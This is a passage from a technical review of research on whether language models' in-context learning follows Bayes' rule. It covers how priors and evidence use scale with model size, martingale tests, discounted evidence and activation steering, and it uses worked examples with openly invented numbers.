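| Falcon 3, 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4 → 74.3 | 0.50 → 0.51 |
| Llama 3, 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8 → 74.7 | 0.58 → 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3 → 75.8 | 0.58 → 0.65 |

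Across all the models tested, the coherence coefficient has a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count. Within families, it rises with every increase in size except between the two largest GPT-2 models. This is good evidence that larger base models use evidence more consistently, at least up to about 14 billion parameters.

The gradients are all well below 1, so every model updates less than Bayes' rule requires. When evidence should multiply the odds by 10, the 8-billion-parameter Llama multiplies them by about 2.9 on average, and the 1.2-billion-parameter one by about 2.4. Larger models mostly under-update less, except for the same two GPT-2 models and a pair of small Pythia models.

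The last column shows that the gradient rises for different reasons in different families. In Llama and Qwen, larger models make bigger updates relative to what Bayes' rule requires, and their updates also follow the evidence more closely. In Falcon, nearly all of the rise comes from the closer match. In Pythia, the largest model makes smaller updates than the smallest, relative to what Bayes' rule requires, and the gradient rises only because its updates follow the evidence more closely.

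Some of the under-updating may come from the measurement. Imran and colleagues found that the gradient is lower when the evidence is less probable, and they suspect this matters because the phrases they used as evidence are far less probable than the options. Improbable phrases are often long, and errors in their token probabilities add up in the likelihood ratio. Random error in the expected updates flattens the fitted line, even for a model that updates correctly. Larger models may simply make smaller errors of this kind. Using evidence of one or two tokens would reduce the problem.

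The study does not clearly show which kind of scale matters. In Pythia, the coefficient tended to rise over the course of training, but the trend was not significant. The coefficient correlated positively with scores on all six ordinary benchmarks, and four of these correlations were significant. The study also leaves out instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use.

### An earlier study that found no gain

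Imran and colleagues contrast their result with that of Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), who found that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, although it did better on other consistency tests. According to Imran and colleagues, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr attributed this to the "reversal curse", the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail to learn "B is A". A test that compares evidence and conclusion in both orders would expose this weakness, but the larger models did better on the novelist items, which also need both orders.

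Imran and colleagues instead suspect that the measure is responsible, because the earlier study scored the size of the errors, not the correlation between expected and observed updates. Suppose the evidence calls for an update of 1 in a small model and 4 in a large one, and the models update by 0.5 and 2.8. The large model makes 70% of its required update and the small one 50%, yet the squared error is 1.44 for the large model and 0.25 for the small one. A model that gave every token the same probability would have no error, since its expected and observed updates would both be zero.

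Error measures do have that flaw, but it may not explain the disagreement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are instruction-tuned, whereas Imran and colleagues tested only base models and did not run their own measure on the two GPT models. Instruction tuning could therefore explain the missing gain.

### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of Bayes' rule that can be checked without measuring any likelihoods. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin, 15 of them heads, and gives the next flip a 31% chance of heads. It then generates 25 more flips, which stay in its context as if they were real. These flips add no information about the coin, so the model's probability of heads, averaged over many such continuations, should still be 31%, as the martingale property requires.

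We can check this for an exact Bayesian who starts with no preference among the possible biases. After 15 heads in 50 flips, the probability of heads is 16/52. It becomes 17/53 if the next flip is heads and 16/53 if it is tails, and the average of the two is

$$\frac{16}{52} \cdot \frac{17}{53} + \frac{36}{52} \cdot \frac{16}{53} = \frac{16}{52}$$

In general, if θ is the unknown bias and π its posterior distribution, a Bayesian's prediction for the flip that comes k places later is

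$$p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = \int p(z \mid \theta)\, \pi(\theta \mid Z_{1:n})\, d\theta$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain k, so the prediction is the same for the next flip and for the hundredth after it. This holds for any prior if the order of the data carries no information, so an odd prior cannot explain a failure. The test therefore separates errors in updating from badly calibrated priors, which Gupta and colleagues blamed for most departures from Bayes' rule on coin flips.

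Passing the test proves less, because a model that ignored the data and always gave heads a probability of one half would also pass. Falck and colleagues therefore added a test of uncertainty. Each continuation that a model generates implies a value for the coin's bias, and the spread of these values should shrink at a known rate as the model sees more real flips.

Falck and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, GPT-3 with 2.7 billion and about 170 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The data were coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve with an unknown mean, and short patient records that listed fever and a diagnosis. They wrote in the prompts that the observations were independent and came from the same source. For the flips and the numbers, each prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 observations, and the models generated 200 continuations per setting,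 either half or twice as long as the data. The researchers then compared the early and late parts of each continuation, using an exact Bayesian model to calculate how much variation to expect by chance.

With coin flips and short continuations, most models passed, except GPT-4 on two of the three coins and the smaller GPT-3, which was generally poor at the task. Violations became more frequent with longer continuations. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated ten times as many flips as they had seen, the proportion of ones kept rising.

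On numbers with a true mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 failed in another way, because the numbers it generated had a variance of only 0.71. The true distribution had a variance of 1, and a Bayesian's predictions must vary more than that, since uncertainty about the mean adds to the spread. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on the patient records. In the test of uncertainty, the large GPT-3 and Mistral came closest to the Bayesian rate, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more certain too slowly as the data grew. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips.

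Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They are right that it is not exact Bayesian inference, but their long continuations are weaker evidence than the rest because, as they point out, a small chance of a slip at each step adds up. With a 1% chance per flip, 22% of 25-flip continuations contain a slip, as do 63% of 100-flip continuations. Slips would not push the proportion of ones steadily in one direction unless one slip raised the chance of another, as might happen if a chance run of ones made further ones more likely.

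These experiments don't isolate the effect of size. The large GPT-3 did much better than the small one, which fits the results of Imran and colleagues. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the most capable models in the set, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is the cause, since these were the only tuned models and GPT-3.5 is otherwise similar to the large GPT-3. When they fine-tuned the small GPT-3 on thousands of simulated coin-flip sequences, it came closer to passing but still failed some checks.

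The test also has the model read its own output, whereas in the flipped-label experiments the experimenter writes every exemplar. A model that drifts when it reads its own output may still respond sensibly to evidence it did not generate.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to something closer to ordinary use. They had the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 repeatedly answer the same common-sense multiple-choice question, with its earlier answers in the context. Because there are only a few possible answers, they could calculate the model's probabilities exactly. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift.

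The early drift violates the martingale property, since a model gains no information from its own answers. Kim and colleagues see the later stability as a sign that the violation is mostly temporary. A stable average is necessary for the property but doesn't guarantee it, because the probabilities could still move predictably after particular sequences of answers, with these movements cancelling out.

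### Evidence that counts for less as it accumulates

The novelist items contain one piece of evidence each, so they cannot show what happens when evidence accumulates. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* derives its discount on later exemplars from earlier measurements of how the loss falls within a prompt. In those measurements, the loss on the nth example, minus the level at which it finally settles, is roughly A/n^α. Adding this up over N examples gives

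$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\, N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

An ideal learner in the same set-up would gain equally from every example, so its total would grow in proportion to N. The model's total divided by the ideal learner's is the discount, γN^(−α), which gets smaller as the prompt gets longer. When α is 0.5, the tenth example adds 16% as much log-odds as the first, and the hundredth adds 5%. When α is 0.25, the figures are 43% and 24%.

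The resulting formula fits well. On five tasks in which the exemplars showed a character's yes-or-no answers, its predictions for held-out conditions had an average correlation with the model's probabilities of 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. For the crossing point, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen.

The held-out conditions differed from the rest in the strength of an intervention on the network's internal activity, not in the number of exemplars. The formula had therefore already been fitted to prompts of every length it was tested on, so the correlations don't show that it can predict the effect of a longer prompt. The formula also fits results averaged over 100 random prompts better than results from individual prompts. The researchers compare this with findings that people's individual judgements may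 be poor while their average is close to optimal.

A good fit also does not show that the models follow Bayes' rule, because the discount α was added to match the data. There may still be a rational reason for the discount. Exemplars from one source tend to resemble each other, and a Bayesian who allowed for this would count a hundred of them as fewer than a hundred independent observations. If this explains the discount, α should depend on how similar the exemplars seem, which could be tested simply by varying their similarity.

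*Belief or Circuitry?* applies the same discounted formula to a task with no ordinary answer. The researchers arranged 16 common nouns in two networks, a four-by-four grid with 24 links and a ring with 16, and wrote out long random walks from word to linked word. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had to continue each walk with a word linked to the last one. After enough text, its accuracy rose along an S-shaped curve.

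When the researchers mixed the two kinds of walk, the grid's crossing point came later as the share of ring text increased. The formula gave the grid a lower prior than the ring, which they attribute to the grid's longer description (96 bits against 64). Two networks are too few to support that explanation, because any difference between two priors will look like a penalty for complexity. The grid also has 50% more links than the ring, so a model that only copied pairs it had seen might need more text to cover them all. The fit is also unreliable in one version of the experiment, because one parameter stopped at the lowest value the researchers had allowed.

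This kind of copying is the main alternative to the Bayesian interpretation. Attention heads called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and promote whatever followed it, which requires no hypothesis about the network as a whole. However, when the text was half grid and half ring, the researchers found the two structures in separate directions of the model's internal activity, whereas simple copying would have blended them. They also transplanted internal activity from a prompt about one network into a prompt about the other. Late in the model, this transferred almost all of the preference for the first network, including links that the receiving prompt had never shown. The transfer of these unseen links is weak evidence against copying, because they almost certainly appeared in the 1,400-token prompt that the activity came from.

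The researchers conclude that copying and inference about structure operate side by side. If so, the fitted "evidence strength" combines two processes, which may not grow with model size at the same rate. The researchers tested one model and left the effect of size to later work.

### Belief drift in long interactions

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined updates one at a time. In one of their games, a model plays repeated rounds against an opponent of one of two types, and the prompt gives the probability of each move for each type. If the first type plays A 70% of the time and the second 30%, seeing A should multiply the odds of the first type by 7/3, whether in the first round or the fifteenth. Imran and colleagues took the likelihoods from the model itself, but Sobotka and colleagues calculated them from the rules of the game, so their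 test compares the model with the correct answer and not just with itself.

They measured each model's belief about the opponent by asking for it and by training a probe, a simple classifier, to read the opponent's type from the network's internal activity. The models were Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 32 billion and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion, all instruction-tuned.

In the early rounds, the beliefs recovered by the probe followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated beliefs did. Both then became less coherent. The probe's coherence coefficient fell to less than half its starting value by the tenth round of the repeated game, and by the third turn of both a poker game and a hidden-identity game. In Llama, the update gradient started at about 1 and later fell below 1.

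The discounted formula predicts a gradient that falls from round to round, so the two lines of work may be measuring the same thing. The probe could also cause some of the fall if it can't represent very strong beliefs, because its log-odds would then level off as the evidence becomes conclusive. But the models also treated rounds unequally. In Llama, the probe could recover the opponent's first and latest moves much more easily than those in the middle, although every move by an opponent with a fixed strategy is equally informative to a Bayesian.

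Llama's initial gradient of about 1 at 70 billion parameters isn't comparable with the 0.457 that Imran and colleagues found at 8 billion, because the likelihoods and the beliefs both came from different sources. The difference is therefore not evidence that larger models follow Bayes' rule more closely. Sobotka and colleagues tested each family mainly at one size, so their results don't show whether updating improves or worsens with size.

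### Which sense of "Bayesian" survives

The models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly in these tests. The base models make less than half of the update that their own likelihoods require, evidence counts for less as it accumulates, and the order of the material affects the result. Kawada and Kellis also found that models give their prior less than its full weight. Larger models come closer to exact inference in some respects, but remain far from it. The update gradient rose by about 0.09 for each tenfold increase in parameters in Llama, and by about 0.14 in Qwen. At those rates it would take another four to six tenfold increases to reach the 1 that Bayes' rule requires, but a straight line through two points is unreliable that far out.

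How closely a model follows Bayes' rule also depends on how it is trained. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, compared three versions of Gemma 2, all with 9 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the differences between them. The task was to infer a user's preferences from earlier choices of flight and recommend the next one out of three. The version trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84% of the time. The version trained on the flights the user actually chose agreed 69% of the time, and the original model did little better than chance.

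Tsvilodub and colleagues also set out four increasingly strict requirements for calling a model a Bayesian decision-maker. It must act like one, represent the beliefs Bayes' rule prescribes, base its actions on those beliefs, and turn the beliefs into choices by the correct calculation. The version with Bayesian training met the first two and partly met the third. On the fourth, it did about as well as its imperfect beliefs allowed. The version that learned from real choices held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected, so a model that behaves wrongly may still hold the relevant belief.

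We can still describe the behaviour of ordinary models by saying that the prior and the evidence contribute roughly additive amounts to the log-odds, as long as the formula discounts later evidence and we apply it to averages over many prompts. The claim that larger models have stronger priors and also use evidence better depends on this additivity, because it treats the two as separate quantities that we can measure. It doesn't depend on an update gradient of 1. If a model always makes 40% of the required update, it uses evidence less well, but the two contributions still add and we can still compare models of different sizes. The next section discusses what the gradient implies for the two opposite trends.

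Predicting how many exemplars a particular model needs before it switches answers also requires knowing that model's discount, α. If α changes with size, a larger model's advantage in a short prompt could shrink or grow in a longer one. Comparisons between sizes should therefore use the same number of exemplars.

The coherence results of Imran and colleagues support the claim that larger base models update in the right direction more reliably, which could be true even if no model made updates of the right size. The stronger claim, that scale turns language models into ideal reasoners, requires exact inference, and the evidence so far is against it. When a study reports only accuracy, as with the decline on Memo Trap, Bayes' rule is only an analogy, because accuracy doesn't show the model's prior or how far the instruction moved it.

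## How can stronger priors and greater use of the prompt grow together?

A larger model can favour a familiar proverb more strongly than a smaller one and still adopt flipped labels more readily, because the odds form of Bayes' rule adds two quantities that can both grow with size. Let *a* be the log-odds of the prior answer against the context answer before the model sees any evidence, so that a stronger prior means a larger *a*. Let *e* be evidence use, the log-odds that each item of evidence adds in favour of the context answer, and let *n* be the number of items. In a choice between the two answers, the probability of the context answer is

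$$P(\text{context answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(a - n e)}$$

with *a* and *e* in natural-log units. The context answer is the more probable one when n·e exceeds *a*.

The two-quantity account claims that *a* and *e* both grow with model size. That alone doesn't determine whether a larger model follows the prompt more often. If *a* grows by Δa from one model to a larger one, and *e* grows by Δe, the larger model gives the context answer a higher probability only if

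$$n\,\Delta e > \Delta a$$

The trend with size therefore depends on the length of the prompt and on which quantity grows faster over the sizes tested. A trend among small models can reverse among large ones, and the same models can show opposite trends on short and long prompts.

### An invented example

The values below are invented. They describe four models of increasing size, each given a proverb with one instruction and film reviews with flipped labels.

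| Quantity | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverb: *a* | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Proverb: *e* per instruction | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Flipped labels: *a* | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Flipped labels: *e* per exemplar | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both quantities grow with size in both tasks. The next table gives the resulting probability of the context answer, in percent, for several prompt lengths, if the items of evidence are independent and equally strong.

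| Prompt | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverb, 1 instruction | 65 | 27 | 8 | 86 |
| Proverb, 3 instructions | 90 | 73 | 62 | nearly 100 |
| Flipped labels, 1 exemplar | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Flipped labels, 4 exemplars | 13 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Flipped labels, 32 exemplars | 20 | 51 | 97 | nearly 100 |

With one instruction, performance on the proverb falls and then recovers as model size increases. The smallest model has barely memorised the phrase, so its prior odds for "fonder" over "heavy" are only 1.2 to 1, and even a weak response to the instruction overturns them. In the third model the prior odds are about 55 to 1. The instruction multiplies the odds of "heavy" by 4.5 in this model, compared with 2.2 in the smallest, so the third model uses the prompt more but still does worse. Performance recovers in the largest model because *e* quadruples while *a*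 hardly changes.

The flipped-label task differs partly because a small model that can tell admiring reviews from scathing ones already associates "positive" with praise. Small models therefore have most of the prior that larger ones have, and *a* rises by only 1.1 across the four sizes, compared with 4 for the proverb. A model has to memorise the words of a proverb, and many small models haven't. The opposite trends that Bae and colleagues found for facts and for code may have the same cause.

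The prompts also differ in how much evidence they contain. Thirty-two exemplars can outweigh a prior that a single exemplar barely changes. If the flipped-label prompt had only one exemplar, larger models would generally follow the flip less often, as they do with the proverb. If the proverb prompt had three independent instructions, all four models would prefer the right ending, and a test that counted correct answers would show no trend with size, although the probabilities would still dip for the middle-sized models.

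### Do priors strengthen with size?

There is good evidence that larger models store more. Fouilhé and colleagues found that recall without any conflicting statement rose with size in the model families they tested. However, recall measures how many facts a model knows, and the account also requires the preference for each known fact to strengthen. Nobody appears to have measured *a* across sizes for the proverbs or the flipped labels.

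A model also has no single value of *a*, since the wording of the question and the surrounding text can change the balance between memory and context. The two quantities therefore apply to a model only for a particular question and wording. A comparison of model sizes must keep the wording fixed, and it needs to be repeated with several wordings before anyone can generalise from it.

An experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues shows how hard it is to say in advance what counts as evidence. They inserted true statements about the capitals of other countries between the false statement and the question. Pythia models of nearly every size gave the false capital less often as this text got longer. This makes sense if the models are predicting how the document continues, since documents that list true capitals usually go on to give true ones. But the accurate statements could equally have made the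 document look reliable and so strengthened the false claim. The Bayesian account is compatible with either result unless the likelihoods are measured.

### Does evidence use grow?

The results with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" give the cleanest support for growth in *e*, and the prize tasks give some less obvious support. In Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. It first sees ten worked examples in which, as the odds suggested, good bets won and bad bets lost. The last question breaks the pattern, for instance with a bad bet that happened to win. McKenzie and colleagues report that small models guess, while many models above about 10²² training operations do worse than guessing because they judge the bet by its outcome.

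The examples in this task are correct but fit two rules, "judge by the odds" and "judge by the outcome", and the larger models pick up the wrong one. No memorised answer competes with the right one, so greater use of the prompt can produce inverse scaling by itself. The best models, GPT-4 and the largest PaLM, recover, presumably because they make better use of the question's wording and give the accidental pattern less weight.

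The update gradient adds less support than it may seem to. We can write evidence use as

$$e = g \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

where g is the gradient, the share of the required update that a model makes. In the Llama family, the rise in g between 1.2 and 8 billion parameters would have raised *e* by only 20% if the likelihood ratio had stayed the same. In the invented flipped-label example, *e* rises twentyfold. Most of any large increase in *e* would therefore have to come from the likelihood ratio, which means that larger models would have to find the same exemplar more telling. That is plausible, since a model that classifies reviews more reliably sees more clearly that a label is flipped, but the tests of the gradient didn't measure this for exemplars.

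If every model had a gradient of 0.4, and so made 40% of the required update, each would need two and a half times as many exemplars as an exact Bayesian with the same prior and likelihoods, but the two opposite trends could still appear. If only the gradient grew with size, larger models would follow the prompt more closely on every task. Falling scores on proverbs therefore require larger models to have a stronger prior, unless the instruction is less informative for them.

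### Do the two quantities add?

The best test of additivity comes from an intervention that changes the prior while leaving the prompt alone. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* uses activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed pattern of numbers to a network's internal activity while it reads a prompt. To find the pattern, they average the activity over prompts that show a behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that show the opposite behaviour. The paper models steering as a constant shift in the log-odds:

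$$\text{log-odds} = s\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where m is the amount of steering, s its strength, b the prior log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour and the last term the evidence from N exemplars. If the prior and the evidence add, steering should move the whole learning curve sideways. It did. Steering towards the behaviour let the model reach the same probability with fewer exemplars, and steering against it had the opposite effect. The shift in log-odds was roughly proportional to m for moderate amounts of steering.

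This supports the form of the account but not its claims about size, because the main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Large amounts of steering also broke the pattern, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

A network can behave additively without having one component for memory and another for context. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work by Li and others in which attention heads that favoured the prompt and heads that favoured memory could swap roles when the conflict changed slightly. They also read off the provisional preference at each layer, and in every family they tested, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The account describes the final sum and does not depend on how the network computes it.

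The Bayesian account may also need a third quantity, the weight a model gives its prior. Kawada and Kellis found that models give their prior less than its full weight. If that weight shrinks with size, a larger model could hold a stronger prior and still rely on it less. The product n·e would also overstate the effect of a long prompt if later examples add less evidence than earlier ones.

### Could the account fit any result?

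If each model is tested on only one prompt length, the claim that both quantities grow can fit any sequence of scores. Suppose four models of increasing size scored 90%, 10%, 70% and 5%. Treated as probabilities of the context answer, these scores give log-odds of about 2.2, −2.2, 0.8 and −2.9. The log-odds equal the evidence from the prompt, n·e, minus the strength of the prior, *a*. If *a* is 0, 5, 10 and 15, the values of n·e that reproduce the scores are 2.2, 2.8, 10.8 and 12.1, so both quantities rise with size. The same method works for any other scores, as long as *a* climbs steeply enough.

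Two prompt lengths are enough to test the claims. The difference between a model's log-odds at the two lengths gives *e*, and *a* follows by subtraction. Either could turn out to fall with model size. A third length tests whether the log-odds rise in a straight line, and a fourth allows for diminishing evidence. Testing four model sizes at four lengths gives 16 measurements for fitting nine numbers if the sizes share one discount, or twelve if each has its own.

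With the PaLM models, Wei and colleagues found that as model size increased, performance followed a U-shape on six of the eleven prize tasks, declined on four and improved on one. Suitable values of *a* and *e* could produce any of these trends, so the published results constrain the account only loosely.

Measuring the two quantities directly would be better than fitting them. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) records the probability that a model gives a hypothesis before it sees any evidence, which is its prior, and again after each short piece of evidence. The running total of the changes in log-odds is the "cumulative weight of evidence". It starts at zero for every model, so models with different priors can be compared. It is measured in decibans, and an increase of ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. The same procedure on a proverb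 or a list of flipped labels would give *a* and *e* without assuming the shape of the curve.

A larger *e* doesn't imply better judgement. In the paper, the model that moved furthest in response to the evidence, Qwen3 without extended reasoning, also had the worst Brier score, which is the average squared error of its probabilities. A model might do this if it started from a poor belief, or if it became too confident on the questions it got wrong.

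### When the wrong answer is a good prediction

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, not for doing what a prompt asks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that inverse scaling may occur when the wrong answer is more probable under this objective. In that case, a model could fail the task because it correctly infers which answer is more probable.

Suppose that when a web page contains a request for a quotation ending in "heavy", followed by "Absence makes the heart grow", the next word is "heavy" 30% of the time and "fonder" 70%. (These figures are also invented.) A perfect predictor would give "heavy" a probability of 0.3. Two-option scoring checks only which word the model gives the higher probability, so this model would score zero on these items, while a poorly trained model that gave "heavy" 0.55 would score 100%. Accuracy would fall from 100% to zero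 as the predictions improved, even though nothing had gone wrong with the updating.

McKenzie and colleagues describe a similar case in computer code. In tests of Codex, larger models wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their performance on clean prompts and on prompts with subtle bugs widened. Buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that responds to a buggy prompt with more bugs is predicting well. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that such failures may be cases of outer misalignment, a mismatch between what training rewards and what people use the model for.

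The objection also implies that *a* and *e* have limits. Training doesn't reward a model for favouring "fonder" more strongly than the text does, so *a* should level off near the true log-odds in the text, and *e* should likewise approach its true value. Those two values would determine a perfect predictor's final odds, which might fall on either side of even. McKenzie and colleagues similarly regard trends on the strong-prior tasks as hard to predict, since larger models might learn when to attend to the prompt or might reproduce the pretraining text more and more closely.

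The recovery at the largest sizes counts somewhat against the objection. If larger PaLM models predict text better, and they do better on Memo Trap than the middle-sized ones, then the middle-sized models probably failed partly because they predicted text poorly. Redefine, where PaLM's accuracy kept falling with size, remains a good candidate for a task where predicting text well leads to the wrong answer. Yet adding one example to the Redefine prompt removed the decline, which suggests that the original prompt doesn't specify the task clearly enough for a model that predicts ordinary documents. A base model receives "Redefine π as 462" as the opening line of a document of unknown kind, whereas a person would read it as an order.

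### Why training might strengthen both

The account needs to explain why a network would become better at both storing answers and using context. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* offers a partial explanation, based on small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In one set-up, each task is an urn with its own proportions of several ball types. The network sees a series of draws and predicts the next. The researchers varied the number of urns in the training set, D, and the number of training steps, N.

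They compared the network with two ideal Bayesian predictors that differ only in their priors. The memorising predictor's prior includes only the D training urns, and it infers which of them produced each series. The generalising predictor's prior allows any proportions, and it estimates them by counting the balls drawn so far. With more draws from an unfamiliar urn, the generalising predictor approaches the true proportions, while the memorising predictor settles on a training urn or a blend of them.

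The paper treats training itself as a Bayesian choice between the two. The log-odds of the memorising predictor over the generalising one are

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

The first term is the evidence from training. It depends on ΔL, the amount by which memorising lowers the loss on the training tasks, and grows with N at a diminishing rate. The second term is a complexity penalty, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A list of urns takes more space than a counting rule, and the list gets longer as D increases.

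Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalises. Later, the advantage of memorising on the training tasks can outweigh the penalty, and the network shifts to memorising. Setting η to zero gives the time of the shift:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Since the exponent is greater than 1, a modest increase in the complexity penalty can greatly delay the shift. If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would make the shift take four times as long. More varied training tasks delay it further, because they also reduce the advantage of memorising.

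The formula has three adjustable numbers for each set-up, which the researchers fitted to the predictions of networks from 11 training runs. It reproduced those predictions closely, including in conditions left out of the fit. Across 72 combinations of set-up and network, the average R² was 0.97 on linear regression, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the rank correlation was 0.97 on the urns. On a classification task, the formula's answer matched the network's 92% of the time.

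Widening some of the network's layers made it memorise more. In the formula, the exponent β fell exponentially with width, so the penalty for complexity was smaller in larger networks. This gives a reason for priors to strengthen with size, but it doesn't show that a larger network uses the prompt better on a new task. In these experiments, widening a network while keeping its training tasks the same moved it towards the memorising predictor, which can't learn new tasks.

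Use of the prompt could grow along with priors if developers increase the variety of the training text as well as the size of the network. Wider networks and longer training favour memorising, while more varied tasks favour generalising, and all three usually increase together when a company builds a larger language model. Web text also contains both material suited to memorising and material suited to generalising. A proverb repeats the same few words across thousands of documents, so storing it takes little capacity. Labelling schemes vary widely, so a rule for inferring them from context covers far more text than a memorised list of schemes. A large language model could therefore memorise the proverb and still learn labels from exemplars.

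Applying these results to proverbs and labels is an extrapolation. The experiments used small networks and one family of tasks at a time, and two predictors explained most of the behaviour. The researchers tested the formula only on series from the training tasks, and they regard their measure of complexity as a crude guide to what is hard for a transformer to learn. But the urn experiments show that claims about "larger" models need to specify what has grown, because extra width and extra variety can have opposite effects on the same network.

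### Larger networks that pick up more noise

Shi and colleagues propose instead that larger models behave as they do with flipped labels because larger networks pick up more features of the input, and therefore more noise. They prove versions of this for two simplified networks.

The simpler one has one layer and one linear attention head. Each task is a linear regression in which every input is a list of d numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and its label is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are hidden and vary between tasks. The network's predictions depend on one matrix, and Shi and colleagues use its rank, r, as a stand-in for model size. The rank is the number of independent directions in the input that the network can use.

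They prove that the best network of rank r keeps the r directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. A larger network keeps the same directions and adds others. After long pretraining prompts, its average squared error on a test prompt with M exemplars is approximately

$$\|\xi\|^2 + \frac{1}{M}\left[(r+1)\|s\|^2 + r\|\xi\|^2 + r\sigma^2\right]$$

where ‖s‖² is the part of the signal that lies in the directions the network keeps, ‖ξ‖² is the part it misses and σ² is the random noise in the labels. Raising the rank reduces what the network misses but increases the terms in brackets, which come from estimating more directions from only M exemplars. Whether a larger network does better depends on which effect is stronger.

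If the small network already covers everything relevant, only the cost is left. The extra error of a network with rank r′ over one with rank r is then approximately

$$\frac{r' - r}{M}\left(\|s\|^2 + \sigma^2\right)$$

With 16 exemplars, ranks of 4 and 16, a signal of 1 and label noise of 1, the smaller network's error is about 0.56 and the larger one's is about 2.06. The gap of 1.5 would shrink to about 0.19 with 128 exemplars.

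The other network has two layers and several attention heads, and its size is the number of heads. Each input has d hidden features with values of +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them. Most pretraining tasks use pairs from a small set of k important features. If the remaining tasks are rare enough, the best small network has units only for the important pairs, while the best large network also has units for other pairs. On a task involving important features, both recover the signal, but the large one picks up more noise. With k = 2 and d = 8, the small network has four heads and the large one has eight, and the expected squared noise is half as large in the small network.

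Shi and colleagues say that the gap in robustness appears only when both pretraining and the test prompt contain noise. Their theory also gives no direct role to pretrained meanings, such as the link between praise and "positive". This matters when every label is flipped, because the flip is then a consistent rule rather than noise. In the linear network, the prediction is a weighted sum of the exemplars' labels, so reversing every label reverses the prediction, and a network of any rank follows the flip as well as it follows ordinary labels. In the two-layer network, the best units come in pairs that respond only to the absolute size of the label signal, so reversing every label leaves the prediction unchanged and no network follows the flip. Neither network reproduces the finding that larger models follow a complete flip and smaller ones do not.

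The theorems therefore fit prompts with some wrong labels better than prompts in which all the labels are wrong. Even for partly wrong labels, the two-quantity account offers a competing explanation. In the invented example with 32 exemplars, suppose each label is flipped at random with a probability of one half. The evidence cancels on average, but some prompts will contain more flipped labels than correct ones. The largest model abandons ordinary labelling if at least 20 of the 32 labels are flipped, which happens in about 11% of prompts. The third model needs at least 24, which happens in about 0.35%, and the two smallest would almost never abandon it. Larger models would then be more sensitive to random labels because each label moves them further.

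The idea that larger networks cover more features might also explain why a small model could give the flipped task no probability. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that middle-sized models can do only an easier distractor task. This fits the account if the prior for that task strengthens before the model can make good use of the actual instruction.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

The clearest test of the two-quantity account is to vary the length of the prompt. On flipped labels, the log-odds of the flipped answer should start lower in larger models and rise more steeply with the number of exemplars. With one or two exemplars, a larger model should give the flipped answer less probability than a smaller one, and the order should reverse as the prompt gets longer. If larger models follow the flip more at every length, including the shortest, the claim about stronger priors fails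 for that task. For proverbs, the decline with size should shrink as the prompt adds independent evidence that the quotation has been altered, such as other altered quotations. Repeating the same instruction would be a poor test, because models often treat copies as new evidence.

Steering could separate the prior from evidence use more directly. An experimenter could steer models of several sizes until they all had the same log-odds without exemplars, and then add the exemplars. Any remaining difference would have to come from evidence use. The account predicts that the decline with size on proverbs should disappear after this adjustment. If it persists, larger models must be making less use of the instruction, which is the original strong-prior hypothesis of McKenzie and colleagues.

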